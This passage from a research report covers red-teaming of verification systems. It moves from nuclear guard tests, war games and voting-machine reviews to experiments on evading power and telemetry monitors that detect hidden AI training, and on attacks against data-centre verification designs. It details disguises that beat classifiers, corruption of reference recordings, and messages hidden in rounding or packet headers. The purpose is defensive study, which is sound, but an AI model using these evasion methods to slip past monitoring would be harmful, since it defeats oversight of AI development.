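The guards worked for Wackenhut Services, a contractor that also helped plan the tests. The Vindicator's *Probe finds guards cheated in nuke plant terrorism drills* reports that Wackenhut received $2.2 million in award fees and a rating of "outstanding" for the period that included the test. Several other companies had held the contract since the 1980s. If the witnesses were right, the main problem was that the arrangement let each contractor help plan the tests of its own guards.

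Nine years later, another security test at Y-12 was compromised, and the DOE inspector general investigated again, publishing *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012). According to the news report *DOE Blamed for Compromised Security Test*, the government emailed the test to the site's main contractor, which forwarded it to a manager at the guard company. It reached shift captains and their subordinates, who treated it as a "training aid" although its heading included the words "Test Key". The email included no specific instruction to keep the test secret. The investigators doubted the guards' claim that they had not meant to cheat, but could not disprove it.

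### Attackers and defenders from one company

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also supervises mock attacks on American nuclear power plants. Before 2001, the attackers could include guards from the plant under test. The NRC later decided that the industry should supply a better-trained permanent team. In June 2004 the industry's association gave the contract to the Wackenhut Corporation, which owned the company at Y-12 and guarded about half of the country's nuclear plants.

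Wackenhut stood to gain if its attackers lost at the plants it guarded and won at those its competitors guarded. After protests from members of Congress and campaigners, the industry association promised that the manager of the attackers would report directly to Wackenhut's chief executive, that the team would include guards from other companies, and that nobody would attack their own plant.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (2006) reports that the association could check the team's membership from its roster but had to take the chief executive's word for the reporting line. The commitments were voluntary, and the NRC could not enforce them. By March 2006, the manager responsible for keeping the attackers separate from the guards had moved to another job in the company.

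The NRC's control of the exercises was a better safeguard. Its staff chose the targets and approved the attack plans, and its contractors followed the attackers. They also knew how long guards should take to respond to each alarm, so a guard who reached the right place too early would look suspicious. Investigators watched exercises at three plants and saw no irregularities. They judged that these measures appeared sufficient to detect a compromised exercise, although nobody could guarantee that the two parts of the company never exchanged information.

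That conclusion seems fair, but three exercises are little evidence, and attackers who planned to lose on purpose would be unlikely to do so while investigators were watching. Comparing the attackers' success at plants that Wackenhut guarded with their success elsewhere would be more informative, but it would take years because the NRC had to test each plant only once every three years.

Danielle Brian of the Project On Government Oversight, a campaign group, told Congress that plants received 8 to 12 weeks' notice of the exercises. Critics also complained that some of the referees who decided which players "died" were volunteers from the plant with no security experience.

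In June 2003 the DOE offered to supply the NRC with attackers, but the NRC's staff left the offer out of the options paper they sent to the commissioners. The inspector general thought they should have included it. If the NRC had accepted, the DOE would probably have hired Wackenhut Services. That company guarded no nuclear power plants, but its guards saw the simulations at Y-12 that same month. Few companies had the necessary experience, and even fewer may be qualified to attack a warhead detector.

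The industry also worried that a permanent team would become more skilled than the attackers plants were legally required to withstand. That concern is reasonable when the rules specify a limited attacker, but when the expected attacker is a state, a sponsor should worry much more about a team that is too weak.

### A war game with a required ending

A sponsor can also spoil a test by needing a particular result. In the summer of 2002, the US military's Joint Forces Command held Millennium Challenge, a three-week war game meant to assess new ideas about fast warfare with superior information. The game cost $250 million and involved 13,500 service members. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led the red team, which played a hostile state in the Gulf.

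Van Riper struck first, with missiles and speedboats full of explosives. According to *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015), the attack sank 19 American ships, including an aircraft carrier, in about ten minutes. The head of Joint Forces Command then ordered the controllers to refloat them.

Van Riper's own account, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), records that the controllers counted only four ships as destroyed, none of them a major warship, because they based the number on what the American side needed to continue. The computer model had unfairly prevented the Americans from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft, but when a retired naval officer removed every hit by those missiles, only one ship came off the list of losses.

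From 29 July, the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and gave orders directly to the red team's chief of staff. The controllers had red air defences switch on their radars so that the Americans could find and destroy them. They refused to let the red team use chemical weapons, and scripted the surrender of two islands that the Americans lacked the forces to attack. When the Americans could not find the red commander, the controllers scripted his location each day until American special forces killed him at the scheduled time.

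The organisers had reasons for intervening. Real troops were waiting to practise a landing and were available for only 36 hours. In a briefing that September, the Department of Defense (2002) distinguished an exercise, which assesses the readiness of forces, from an experiment like this one, which tests a hypothesis. Refloating the ships was sensible if the alternative was to send 13,500 people home, provided the first result still counted.

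But officials then said that the event had validated every major concept. Joint Forces Command later acknowledged in its final report that it had limited the red team until "the end state was scripted", which ensured an American victory. A test cannot support a hypothesis if the organisers would have produced the same outcome whether or not it was true.

Zenko points out that Van Riper was not neutral either. He was a prominent sceptic of the new ideas and set out to show their weaknesses. That bias is useful in a red team, whose job is to win, as long as the referees are impartial, but here the referees answered to the command whose ideas were being tested.

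According to the National Security Archive (2024), one of its researchers requested Van Riper's report in 2013, and the Pentagon released part of it eleven years later, after five agencies had reviewed it.

### Outside researchers with permission to publish

California avoided several of these problems when it reviewed its voting machines in 2007. It hired the University of California, which had no machines to sell, to assemble the teams. The California Secretary of State (2007) said the teams would combine voting specialists with security experts who might never have worked on voting machines and could take a fresh look. Some researchers read the source code, others read the documents, and red teams attacked the machines. Matt Blaze, in *California voting systems code review now released*, counts 42 researchers, who examined systems from three manufacturers.

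In *Overview of Red Team Reports*, Matt Bishop (2007) writes that the red teams did not assume manufacturers or counties had taken extra precautions. Under those conditions, the teams could compromise all three systems. The California Secretary of State published their reports, and on 3 August withdrew approval of the machines and reapproved them under stricter conditions.

Critics called the red teams unrealistic. Schneier's *More on the California Voting Machine Review* quotes Blaze's reply that the teams succeeded because the machines' built-in protections did not work properly, as the source code reviews showed. Blaze was probably right about the machines, but the red teams did not test whether a county's locks and staff could stop the same attacks. That omission matters less for a treaty instrument, because the host supplies most of the locks and staff.

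The sponsor still influenced the review by setting its schedule. Bishop called time the study's major problem, and the team that attacked one of the systems had about four weeks. The short deadline did little to weaken the conclusions because the teams found serious flaws anyway. If they had found none, the manufacturers could have advertised a clean report even though the search was far from complete.

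Academics have an incentive to overstate what they find, because studies that fail to break a system are rarely published. If they publish their evidence, the manufacturer's engineers can check it, which limits exaggeration.

An international body sells no equipment and has no weapons to hide, but it depends on its members for money and staff. The CTBTO, for example, organises its own inspection rehearsals and has to persuade governments that its methods work. Its evaluators are independent, but they can judge only the scenario the organisers chose.

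### When the tester might want to cheat

Any of these testers might miss, hide or exaggerate a flaw. A rival state might also exploit it. Suppose a state that will host inspections helps test a detector and finds a way to fool it. The state can report the flaw, which the designers will then repair, or keep it secret and use it to cheat.

Let V be the value to the state of a secret way to cheat, R the value of reporting the flaw, and q the chance that the other side finds it too. If the other side finds the flaw, the designers repair it and the secret becomes worthless. Keeping the flaw secret is therefore worth (1 − q)V on average, while reporting it is worth R.

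If V = 10 and R = 4, then at q = 0.3 keeping the flaw is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, more than the 4 from reporting it. At q = 0.7, keeping it is worth only 3, so the state does better to report it. The two options are equal at q = 1 − R/V = 0.6.

On this reasoning, a would-be cheater reports the flaws that the other side would probably have found anyway and keeps the obscure ones secret. A long list of reported flaws is therefore weak evidence of honesty, because a state could report a dozen easy ones to earn a reputation for openness while hiding the one that mattered.

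V depends on whether the state plans to cheat. If it doesn't, V is close to zero and reporting is always better. A country without nuclear weapons, such as Norway, has no warheads to hide and so no use for a fake that passes as one. It might still be tempted to keep quiet about a flaw that leaks the host's secrets. It is therefore natural for states that only inspect to search for ways to fool the instrument, and for the host to search for leaks.

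Even when intelligence agencies test their own country's equipment, they may want to keep a flaw secret so they can exploit it in similar equipment abroad. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) proposes that American intelligence agencies test the security of AI infrastructure while private companies try to corrupt the models. The agencies have the skills, but the proposal would be safer if it required them to report whatever they find.

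The model leaves out much. A state can only guess q, and it may underestimate its rivals. Still, it should be raising its guess, because two AI companies recently found weaknesses in widely used cryptography within months of each other.

### Ways to make honesty pay

The two sides can run separate national teams, so that neither depends on the other's honesty. Extra teams also raise q. If each team on the other side has an independent 30 per cent chance of finding the flaw, three teams are enough to make reporting the better choice:

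| Teams on the other side | Chance that at least one finds the flaw | Average value of keeping it | Value of reporting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 7.0 | 4 |
| 2 | 51% | 4.9 | 4 |
| 3 | 66% | 3.4 | 4 |

Teams with the same training would overlap in what they find, so the true chances would be lower. The calculation also assumes that the other side reports what it finds. If both states host inspections and both want to cheat, each may find the flaw and keep it secret, leaving it unrepaired. Including a team from a state that only inspects would help prevent this.

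A mixed team, with members from both sides, makes it harder to hide a flaw that the whole team has seen. But a member with a promising idea can keep it private or steer colleagues away from it. Mixed teams also can't share classified knowledge of warheads, which the best spoof might depend on. They are probably most useful for commercial electronics and software, which involve fewer secrets.

Testing in a neutral country, with local staff controlling the building and the records, prevents either side from tampering with the equipment or quietly stopping a successful attack. But a visiting expert could still notice a flaw and work out how to exploit it after returning home.

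Rewards raise R. With q at 0.3, R would have to exceed 7 for reporting a flaw to be the better choice. The prizes in ordinary bug bounties are far too small for that, but a treaty could offer something a state values more, such as an extra inspection of its choice. The parties would have to exclude flaws in components the claimant had supplied from the reward. Otherwise a state could build in a flaw, "discover" it and collect the reward.

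Organisers can also plant flaws to audit the testers. Suppose a competent team finds 60 per cent of planted flaws. If the organisers plant ten, an honest and competent team has about a 1 per cent chance of reporting two or fewer. A team that reports so few is probably either weak or hiding something, and its clean report deserves little trust.

Flaws planted to test a red team's honesty have to look as useful to a cheater as real ones, or a dishonest team will report the planted flaws and keep the real ones secret. A state caught with a hidden switch could also claim that it planted the switch as a test. The organisers should therefore give a third party a sealed list of the planted flaws before the exercise, and remove every one before the equipment goes into use.

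None of these measures helps much if the sponsor can suppress the results, so the parties should agree on publication rules before anyone knows what the team will find. California set such rules in a contract, which barred the researchers from commenting publicly for 45 days but left the state free to publish their reports. Under a treaty, every party should receive the full report on the same day, so that none can exploit a flaw before the others know about it.

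### Does publication teach cheaters?

Publishing an attack may give cheaters a method they would not have found. A researcher who had examined a Dominion voting machine for a lawsuit answered this objection on the blog of Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre. The researcher argued that adversaries can readily find the same or similar problems themselves, while election officials need the report to protect their systems.

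This amounts to a claim that q is high. The claim is convincing for flaws that a small team can find in a few weeks, but less so for flaws that take specialists years to find. Much also depends on who the cheater is. A host state with the design documents and its own weapons physicists would learn relatively little from publication, while a less capable state that had signed the same treaty might learn a lot.

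Immediate publication is also riskier when repairs are slow, as they would be for instruments under seal in another country. The California Secretary of State's *Summary of Results from California Testing* describes a compromise used in a later test of voting machines. The testers wrote public reports on everything they had examined and put the security-sensitive details in confidential ones. Treaty parties could do the same and release the details once they had repaired the flaw or a fixed deadline had passed. Without the deadline, an embarrassed government could keep the details secret by never finishing the repair.

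## Evasion experiments on monitors of AI computing

Researchers who build monitors for AI data centres usually publish the evasion methods they try, which carries little risk while no treaty depends on the monitors. Most of their experiments test whether a monitor can distinguish training from inference, the use of a finished model, by side effects such as the electricity the chips draw. A monitor would have to rely on such side effects if an agreement let a data centre run inference but not training, because the host would not show the inspector a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or the data it processes.

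### Why training leaves a different trace

In inference, a chip does a forward pass, running the input through the model to produce an output. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how each weight contributed to the error, and then an optimizer update, which changes the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a given text uses about three times as much energy as inference on it. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, argue that a cheater can move this energy use around but cannot eliminate it.

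Total energy is weak evidence on its own, because the inspector doesn't know how much text the chips are processing. The energy a calculation uses also varies with the number format and the chip's settings. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured this variation on NVIDIA A100 chips. In the worst case, a power record could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity. Under the tightest extra restrictions the paper considered, which included recomputing the declared work, the figure fell to about 6 per cent.

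The pattern over time is more informative. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the current flowing into a single H200, a type of graphics processing unit (GPU) that data centres use for AI. The optimizer update stood out most clearly, as a brief dip in the current, probably because the chip spends the update waiting for its memory.

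When many GPUs train a model together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results, typically about once a second, so the power draw of the whole building rises and falls in rhythm. Ordinary inference has no such rhythm, because users' requests arrive at irregular times. But Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) warn in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* that some permitted work, such as processing a large batch of documents overnight, may have one.

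### Five rounds between monitor and evader

Rahman and Tajdari trained a classifier, a program that labels each stretch of GPU readings as training or not. It used nine readings that NVIDIA GPUs report about once a second, including power, temperature, clock speed and memory use. To collect them, the researchers ran 1,404 jobs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, for about 117 GPU-hours in total. Of these jobs, 867 were training, 421 of which they had disguised as something else.

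In each of five rounds, the researchers invented new disguises to defeat the current classifier, then retrained it on examples of them. They ended with 20 families of disguise. To estimate how well the classifier would perform on an unfamiliar disguise, they also retrained it without one family and tested it on that family.

| Round | Kind of disguise | Training detected before retraining | Detected after retraining, with the tested family left out |
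|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how heavily the chip is used | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory or imitating non-AI work | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Mixing training with inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4 | Combined methods on one GPU | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4 | Spreading the work over several GPUs | 71–100% | 100% |
| 5 | Methods designed with knowledge of the classifier | 6–100% | 43–87% |

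Once the classifier had examples of a family, it detected that family every time. Its overall accuracy of 98.2 per cent, the share of 30-second windows from honest and disguised jobs that it labelled correctly, largely reflects this easier task. The classifier had not seen the runs it was judging, but it could have learned from other runs with the same disguise.

The 43–87 per cent figure covers only the two families from round five. The classifier was retrained without each family before being tested on it. It detected 87.4 per cent of the disguised training that adjusted the whole model, and 42.6 per cent of the disguised training that adjusted only a small number of parameters. In both cases the evader had mixed the training with other work. The 42.6 per cent result is based on only three variants of the disguise.

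Even 43 per cent may be optimistic. The evader in round five had studied the round-four classifier, which the researchers retrained before measuring the 43 per cent. Without the retraining, detection fell as low as 6 per cent. Rahman and Tajdari call this a "disaster scenario", comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier. But a treaty host could probably get the classifier without stealing it, because it would expect to examine the monitor before certifying it. It could then test disguises against its own copy until one worked, and the inspector would not know that the classifier needed retraining.

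The results for several GPUs are more encouraging. The classifier detected at least 99.6 per cent of training in the four families that spread work over several chips, even when it had no examples of the family being tested. Chips that train together have to exchange a lot of data, which gives the evader more to disguise. This case matters more for a treaty because large models need thousands of chips, but the largest system in the experiment had eight.

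The classifier also mislabelled 3.06 per cent of the windows of permitted work as training. A GPU doing only inference goes through 2,880 such windows a day, so it would trigger about 88 false flags daily. In the experiment, 97.4 per cent of flagged windows were training, but that was partly because most of the jobs were training. If only one window in 1,000 were training, about 97 per cent of flags would be false at the same error rates. An inspector could set a stricter threshold, but would then miss more disguised training.

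All these results depend on the counter readings being genuine. In a data centre, the host's software passes on the readings, so the host could replace them with readings from a permitted job. Rahman and Tajdari assume that special hardware would prevent this. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that without such hardware, no improvement to the classifier would help.

Measurements outside the GPU can reveal activity that its counters miss. On one desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the GPU's power readings with those from a smart plug at the wall. Some disguises kept the computer's main processor busy, so the rest of the machine drew 180 to 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific jobs, a difference the GPU counters did not register. Because a host could fake the counters, Rahman plans to try thermal cameras, microphones and magnetic sensors instead in a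 project described on the funding site Manifund.

### Measuring the current from outside

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the GPU's power cable. If an inspector owned the probe, the host could not change its readings through software, but the probe would need protection from physical tampering. In recordings of 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, their detector told training, inference and other work apart with 97 per cent accuracy.

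Gargiulo and Kulp then tested four kinds of evasion, each time fitting the detector to three and testing it on the fourth. It caught at least 99 per cent of the training in every case except light training mixed with inference, where it caught only 48 to 88 per cent. This kind was also the hardest for the chip counters. Adding a rule for detecting the optimizer update's brief dip raised detection to at least 98 per cent. However, they designed the rule for this evasion, so the higher figure does not show how well the detector would handle an unfamiliar one.

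The evasions reduced training speed by 28 to 69 per cent. At the upper end, a run would take more than three times as long. The light training that was hardest to detect is also less useful to a cheater who wants to build a large new model, because it changes only a small part of the model.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, built a monitor without using examples of cheating. Its model came only from recordings of the host's declared work, inference and idling, and the monitor flagged anything that looked different. This is an advantage in a treaty because the inspector doesn't have to predict the host's disguise.

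Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of a GPU's current draw with the same type of probe and tried five evasion strategies. The monitor flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the windows that contained prohibited training, including disguised training. When training alternated with declared inference, the monitor detected all 188 hidden episodes, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

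The monitor made 188 detections without a miss, which by the rule of three puts its miss rate below about 1.6 per cent for episodes like these. That limit does not apply to an attacker who adapts to what the monitor flags, because none of the five evasions did so.

### When the reference recording is wrong

A monitor that compares current activity with a recording of permitted work depends on the accuracy of that recording. Kimpson tested two kinds of faulty recording. One left out idle time, and the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle. Inspectors would notice this immediately and make a new recording.

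The other, much more dangerous error occurs if the host secretly trains a model while the inspector is making the recording, because the monitor will then treat training as permitted work. Kimpson found that the monitor could then miss hidden training while raising no alarms on declared work. To the inspector, this would look the same as an honest host and a good monitor. Warhead templates have the same initialisation problem.

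Inspectors could check for this by asking the host to train a model openly and seeing whether the monitor raises an alarm. This test would expose a crude corruption of the recording, but if the host had corrupted it with only one disguised form of training, the monitor might flag the open training and still miss the disguised form. Inspectors could instead make the recording themselves on a chip they controlled, but that chip might not match the host's chips well enough. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded only one GPU and acknowledge that they have not shown their detector would work on others.

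A host may also need a new reference recording when its permitted work changes, such as when it starts running a new model or updates its software. The new recording gives the host another opportunity to corrupt the monitor.

### An evader who knows the monitor

In their work on power meters for whole data centres, Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated a better-informed cheater, a host that knows how the detector works and its alarm threshold. They tried eight evasion strategies, and only extreme irregularity in the training schedule worked well. Its strongest form hid training in 73 per cent of five-minute windows.

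Over a full day, the monitor still caught 87 per cent of runs that used this form. Nearly all the others would have escaped even if it had watched longer. The runs that escaped had particular rhythms, so a host that chose its rhythm deliberately could probably escape more often than the 13 per cent average. However, in a small real training run, the irregular schedule needed 93 per cent more computation to reach the same result. That might deter a company, but a state that badly wanted the model could afford to nearly double its computing costs.

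Kimpson and colleagues did not model a host with enough batteries to smooth out the rhythm altogether. Data centres may install such batteries for legitimate reasons, since large swings in demand strain the electricity grid. An inspector could then place another meter between the batteries and the chips.

| Experiment | Did the evasions adapt to the monitor? | Could the host falsify the readings? | Test system |
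|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Yes, but not to the final classifier | Yes, unless special hardware prevents it | Up to eight GPUs |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | No | Not through software | One GPU |
| Kimpson | No | Not through software, but it could corrupt the reference recording | One GPU |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Yes | No, by assumption | A simulated data centre |

In all four experiments, the people who built the monitor also chose the evasions, as in the university tests with fake warheads. The evader had full knowledge of the monitor only in the simulation, whose power traces nobody has yet checked against a real data centre. Rahman and Tajdari have released their code and invited others to beat the classifier. They acknowledge that they did not test evaders who write their own low-level software for the chips, which a state could easily do.

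### One false alarm on many chips

One false alarm every 8.8 hours, or about 2.7 a day, may be tolerable for a single chip. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a cluster at Meta with 83,000 GPUs. If each GPU had a separate monitor with the same false alarm rate, inspectors would receive about 9,400 alarms an hour, or 226,000 a day, from an honest host. Reducing this to one a day for the whole cluster would require each monitor to average only one false alarm every 227 years.

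The rate is very uncertain because it comes from a single alarm. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about one alarm every hour and a half to one every two weeks. Even at one every two weeks, the cluster would produce nearly 6,000 alarms a day. For comparison, the United States carries out about 30,000 workplace safety inspections a year, according to *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026).

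Inspectors could respond to the total number of alarms instead of investigating each one. If each chip set off one alarm every 8.8 hours, 83,000 chips would produce about 157 alarms a minute. If the alarms were independent, a minute with more than 220 would occur less than once a year. If the monitors worked as well as in Kimpson's experiment, a hidden training job on 1,000 chips would add hundreds of alarms within a minute, which inspectors could easily spot.

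But alarms in a data centre are unlikely to be independent, because the chips share power supplies, cooling and software, and many run the same model. If a software update or a change in cooling set off alarms on 1 per cent of the chips, the total would rise by 830, about as much as if the host were training a model on 830 chips. Inspectors who raised their threshold to allow for such events could miss a training job of that size. A cheating host could also cause harmless mass alarms on purpose until the inspectors stopped taking them seriously.

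A single meter for the whole building avoids multiplying the false alarm rate by the number of chips. In the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, such a meter raised three false alarms in 2,000 honest days, or about one every two years. They caution that false alarms in a real building could be more correlated, for example because the same background job runs for weeks. An inspector would therefore need to set the threshold using power records taken in that building while nobody was training there. This would give the host another chance to corrupt the reference, by training in secret while the inspector collected the records.

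## Attacking complete AI verification installations

A power meter can suggest that a data centre is training a model, but it cannot show which model, or what people use a finished model for. Designers of complete installations therefore want to record everything that enters or leaves the host's computers and then rerun a small part of the work, without revealing the host's secrets to the inspector.

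*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, combines several devices into a design for a complete verification installation. It assumes that the host and the inspector are rival states, that each has the help of all its own companies, and that neither trusts the other's chips.

### From a customer's question to a verdict

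Suppose a customer sends a question to a chatbot in the host's data centre. The servers work in groups of a few hundred chips, and each group can communicate with the outside world only through certain cables. A network tap on each cable copies the traffic in both directions and turns each batch of data into a short number called a hash. If anyone changed the data, the hash would no longer match, and nobody can reconstruct the data from the hash.

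The tap sends the inspector only the hashes. A glass splitter in the outgoing fibre gives the host the same signal, so the host can check that the tap is sending nothing else. The host keeps the data and writes a manifest, a list of what each stretch of traffic contained. The host cannot later swap the chatbot's answer for a more innocent one, because the inspector already has the hash.

Perhaps months later, the inspector picks some of the hashes at random. The host feeds the matching data into an isolated room in its own building, which contains at least three sets of computers. The host trusts one, the inspector trusts another, and a third party supplies the last. Each set checks the data against the hashes, reruns the declared work and checks whether it followed the rules, for example by using an approved model. A verdict leaves the room only if all the sets agree. Neither side has to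 trust the other's chips, which would avoid much of the trouble that designers of warhead detectors have had with authentication.

The host fails the check if it cannot supply the data or if the data do not match the hash. If the rerun gives a different answer, the host may have lied, or somebody may have recorded the wrong software version. If the computers disagree with one another, the two sides have to investigate. The inspector's computer could cause disagreements on purpose, since each one leaks one bit of information about the host's data. The parties therefore need to agree in advance how many disagreements to tolerate.

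Sampling reduces the number of records the inspector has to rerun. If 1 record in 1,000 is false, a random sample of 3,000 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false record, whether the data centre produced a million records or a trillion. The host cannot tailor its records to the sample, because it committed to them before the inspector chose which to check. But a 95 per cent chance of catching the host holds only if rerunning a false record always exposes it. If the host can disguise false records so that they pass half the time, the chance falls to 78 per cent, and if the disguise always works, a larger sample will not help.

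The host could hide messages in rounding differences if the inspector accepts near matches. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and occasionally the word a chatbot chooses. The design therefore requires the host to record whatever affects the rounding, such as the type of chip, the software versions and the number of requests the chips processed together.

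### Work that never crosses the tap

A host could also train a model inside the building and keep it there for the time being. Memory wipes are meant to prevent this. The inspector makes the host fill all its memory with random-looking numbers, then asks for some of them back. If the host has stored them all, it must have erased everything else, including any half-trained model.

The host might instead send its results out by another route, such as radio signals or fluctuations on the power lines. Cankaya recommends using filters, enclosures and jammers to keep such side channels below kilobits per second, because eliminating them would be much harder. At one kilobit per second, sending out a model with a trillion eight-bit weights would take about 250 years. But the host could still send out about 11 megabytes a day, enough for several long books. The limit is therefore much better at stopping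 a host from removing a newly trained model than at stopping it from using an approved model for a forbidden purpose, where the result may be a few pages of text. Cankaya considers the second violation the hardest to detect.

Ordinary traffic can carry hidden messages too. Each data packet has a header with addresses and other technical details, some of which the sender can choose freely. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a gateway that overwrites the freely chosen details with random numbers and removes patterns in packet timing. If one side chose the random numbers, it could hide a message in them, so each side commits to a number before either reveals its own. The gateway leaves customers' questions unchanged because rewriting them might make the service worse, so an outside accomplice could still hide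 instructions in a question.

### Attacks on paper

Analysts can look for ways around such a design before anyone builds it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) did this for a wide range of methods, drawing on published research and 18 expert interviews. They group the methods into six layers: security features inside AI chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

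They also list four things an inspector has to establish. The host's declarations must be accurate, the declared work must follow the rules, the known data centres must not be doing undeclared work, and there must be no hidden data centres. A sensible cheater will violate whichever condition the inspector checks least well. If the inspector has a 95 per cent chance of catching a false declaration but only a 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre, the host will build a hidden data centre, and the whole system's detection probability will be about 30 per cent.

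Baker and colleagues call the six layers largely independent. If each had an independent 50 per cent chance of catching a violation, the six together would have a 98 per cent chance. But whistleblower programmes, interviews and much intelligence work depend on somebody involved giving the secret away, and a state that used a small, loyal team might defeat all three at once. Baker and colleagues expect cheaters to be able to get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. If the technical layers caught nothing and the other three succeeded or failed together, the chance of catching a violation would fall to 50 per cent.

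Cankaya's analysis is more optimistic because it assumes that a cheater wants to stay hidden. On this view, a state will not cheat if the probability of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught is greater than the expected gain. If the loss would be ten times the gain, a detection probability slightly above 10 per cent is enough. Cankaya acknowledges, however, that a failed check does not show whether the host cheated or a machine malfunctioned. If the host could plausibly blame a malfunction, and this reduced the expected loss to twice the gain, the inspector would need a detection probability above 50 per cent.

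The host can also build a replica and practise in secret until an attack works reliably. Cankaya replies that the host would still have to get past every layer at once, each time it cheated. That helps only if the layers fail for different reasons, and a well-rehearsed host would presumably target whatever the layers share, such as the guards or the power supply.

Paper analysis is cheap and can cover attacks that would be too expensive to try. But an analyst can easily assume that the equipment was installed correctly, and paper analysis did not reveal that the seals would peel off the walls in Norway. Cankaya's worked example assumes correct installation, though Cankaya describes the draft's threat model as underdeveloped and published the draft partly to invite corrections.

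### Bench tests of the parts

Engineers have started to test some of the components. Amodo Design, a hardware firm, describes its pilot system in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The system combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips. Amodo is also studying power measurements and memory wipes, and it supplied the chip and sensors for the electrical current measurements that Kimpson used to detect hidden training.

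Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* reports the most detailed results. The inspector sends a starting number, from which the host's machine calculates enough further numbers to fill its memory. The inspector then asks for the numbers at random locations and sets a deadline too short for the machine to recalculate them. The host has to wipe every device at the same time, or it could move secret data from one to another.

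The deadline in Amodo's calculations is one millisecond. The processor it tested can do about 40,900 steps in that time, but recalculating a missing number takes at least 65,536. The safety margin is therefore a factor of 1.6, and a host that secretly installed a processor twice as fast might be able to cheat. Amodo expects real networks to respond much faster than a millisecond, so the inspector could probably set a shorter deadline and widen the margin.

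The wipe is slow. Scaling up from its tests on H200s, Amodo estimates that wiping a tray of NVIDIA's newer GB200 chips would take about 43 minutes without disks and about 24 hours with 15 terabytes of disk storage. The 24-hour estimate is based on a single one-terabyte drive, which averaged about 170 megabytes a second over the whole disk, though its maker advertised 4,000. Writing to several drives at once might be much faster.

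A 43-minute wipe once a day would take up about 3 per cent of a data centre's working time, which a host might accept. A 24-hour wipe would be practical only occasionally. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests wiping memory every few minutes, so that a developer could not finish copying a newly trained model to other servers. Both of Amodo's estimates are far too long for that.

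Amodo measured how fast a cooperative machine can wipe its memory by filling it, not whether a cheater could keep some data from being erased. The operating system has to stay in memory during the wipe, and Amodo hopes to keep the unwiped part below one gibibyte, which could still be enough to save the results of light training. Network switches have memory too, and Cankaya asks what a host could hide in the parts of a disk that nobody can erase. Amodo has since corrected its first published wipe times, which were wrong because the analysis left out part of the security requirement.

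In a bench test of recomputation, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) used software to imitate the rounding of several types of NVIDIA chip and reproduced their output exactly, without using the same hardware. An inspector could therefore reject any output that didn't match exactly, which would prevent the host from hiding messages in rounding differences. The method does not work if the host's software adds numbers in an unpredictable order, so a treaty would have to forbid that.

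One expert told Baker and colleagues that imitating a chip to repeat a calculation takes about 10,000 times as much computing as the original. Even so, rechecking one calculation in a million this way would take only about 1 per cent as much computing as the data centre does. That would be feasible for an inspector who needs a few thousand samples from billions of records.

These results show that the parts can work when nobody interferes with them. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* summarises Amodo's status report on the field. Amodo found good progress on algorithms, but graded recomputation server security, tap installation and physical security as not on track, and red-teaming of recomputation as not started. Amodo wrote an account of its pilot after July 2026 and mentioned no attempts to attack it.

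### Lucid's testbed

The start-up Lucid Computing wants an independent team to attack a complete verification system in a working data centre. It is building a testbed at a government-funded European research institute that runs computing clusters for domestic users. The first version adds monitoring equipment to two servers, each with eight NVIDIA H100 chips, and the servers will continue to do their normal work.

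| Claim to verify | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Where the chips are | An identity built into each server's hardware, which auditors check against its location |
| How the host uses them | A signed list of jobs, compared with power and network measurements |
| Which model they are running | Attestation by the processors |

A separate control board starts before each server, checks its built-in software and signs the power readings. Other devices limit and measure the network traffic. A computer inside the cluster compares all this evidence with the list of jobs and issues a signed receipt.

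Lucid builds and repairs the system, and the institute decides how to attack it. Lucid does not see the test plan in advance, which should prevent a leak like the one at Y-12. The two sides also agree before testing starts on publication rules that require them to publish failures. The institute's targets include forged attestations, false power readings, tampering with the chips that store start-up software, hidden network routes, floods of traffic, side channels and physical tampering. Because the institute also runs the cluster, its red team could have much the same access as a treaty host.

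Lucid has set four targets for the project:

- It should estimate computing from power use to within 10 per cent on standard H100 tests.
- It should detect any unauthorised move of the chips.
- It should detect network traffic above the approved limits.
- It should repair every flaw rated high or critical that the red team finds.

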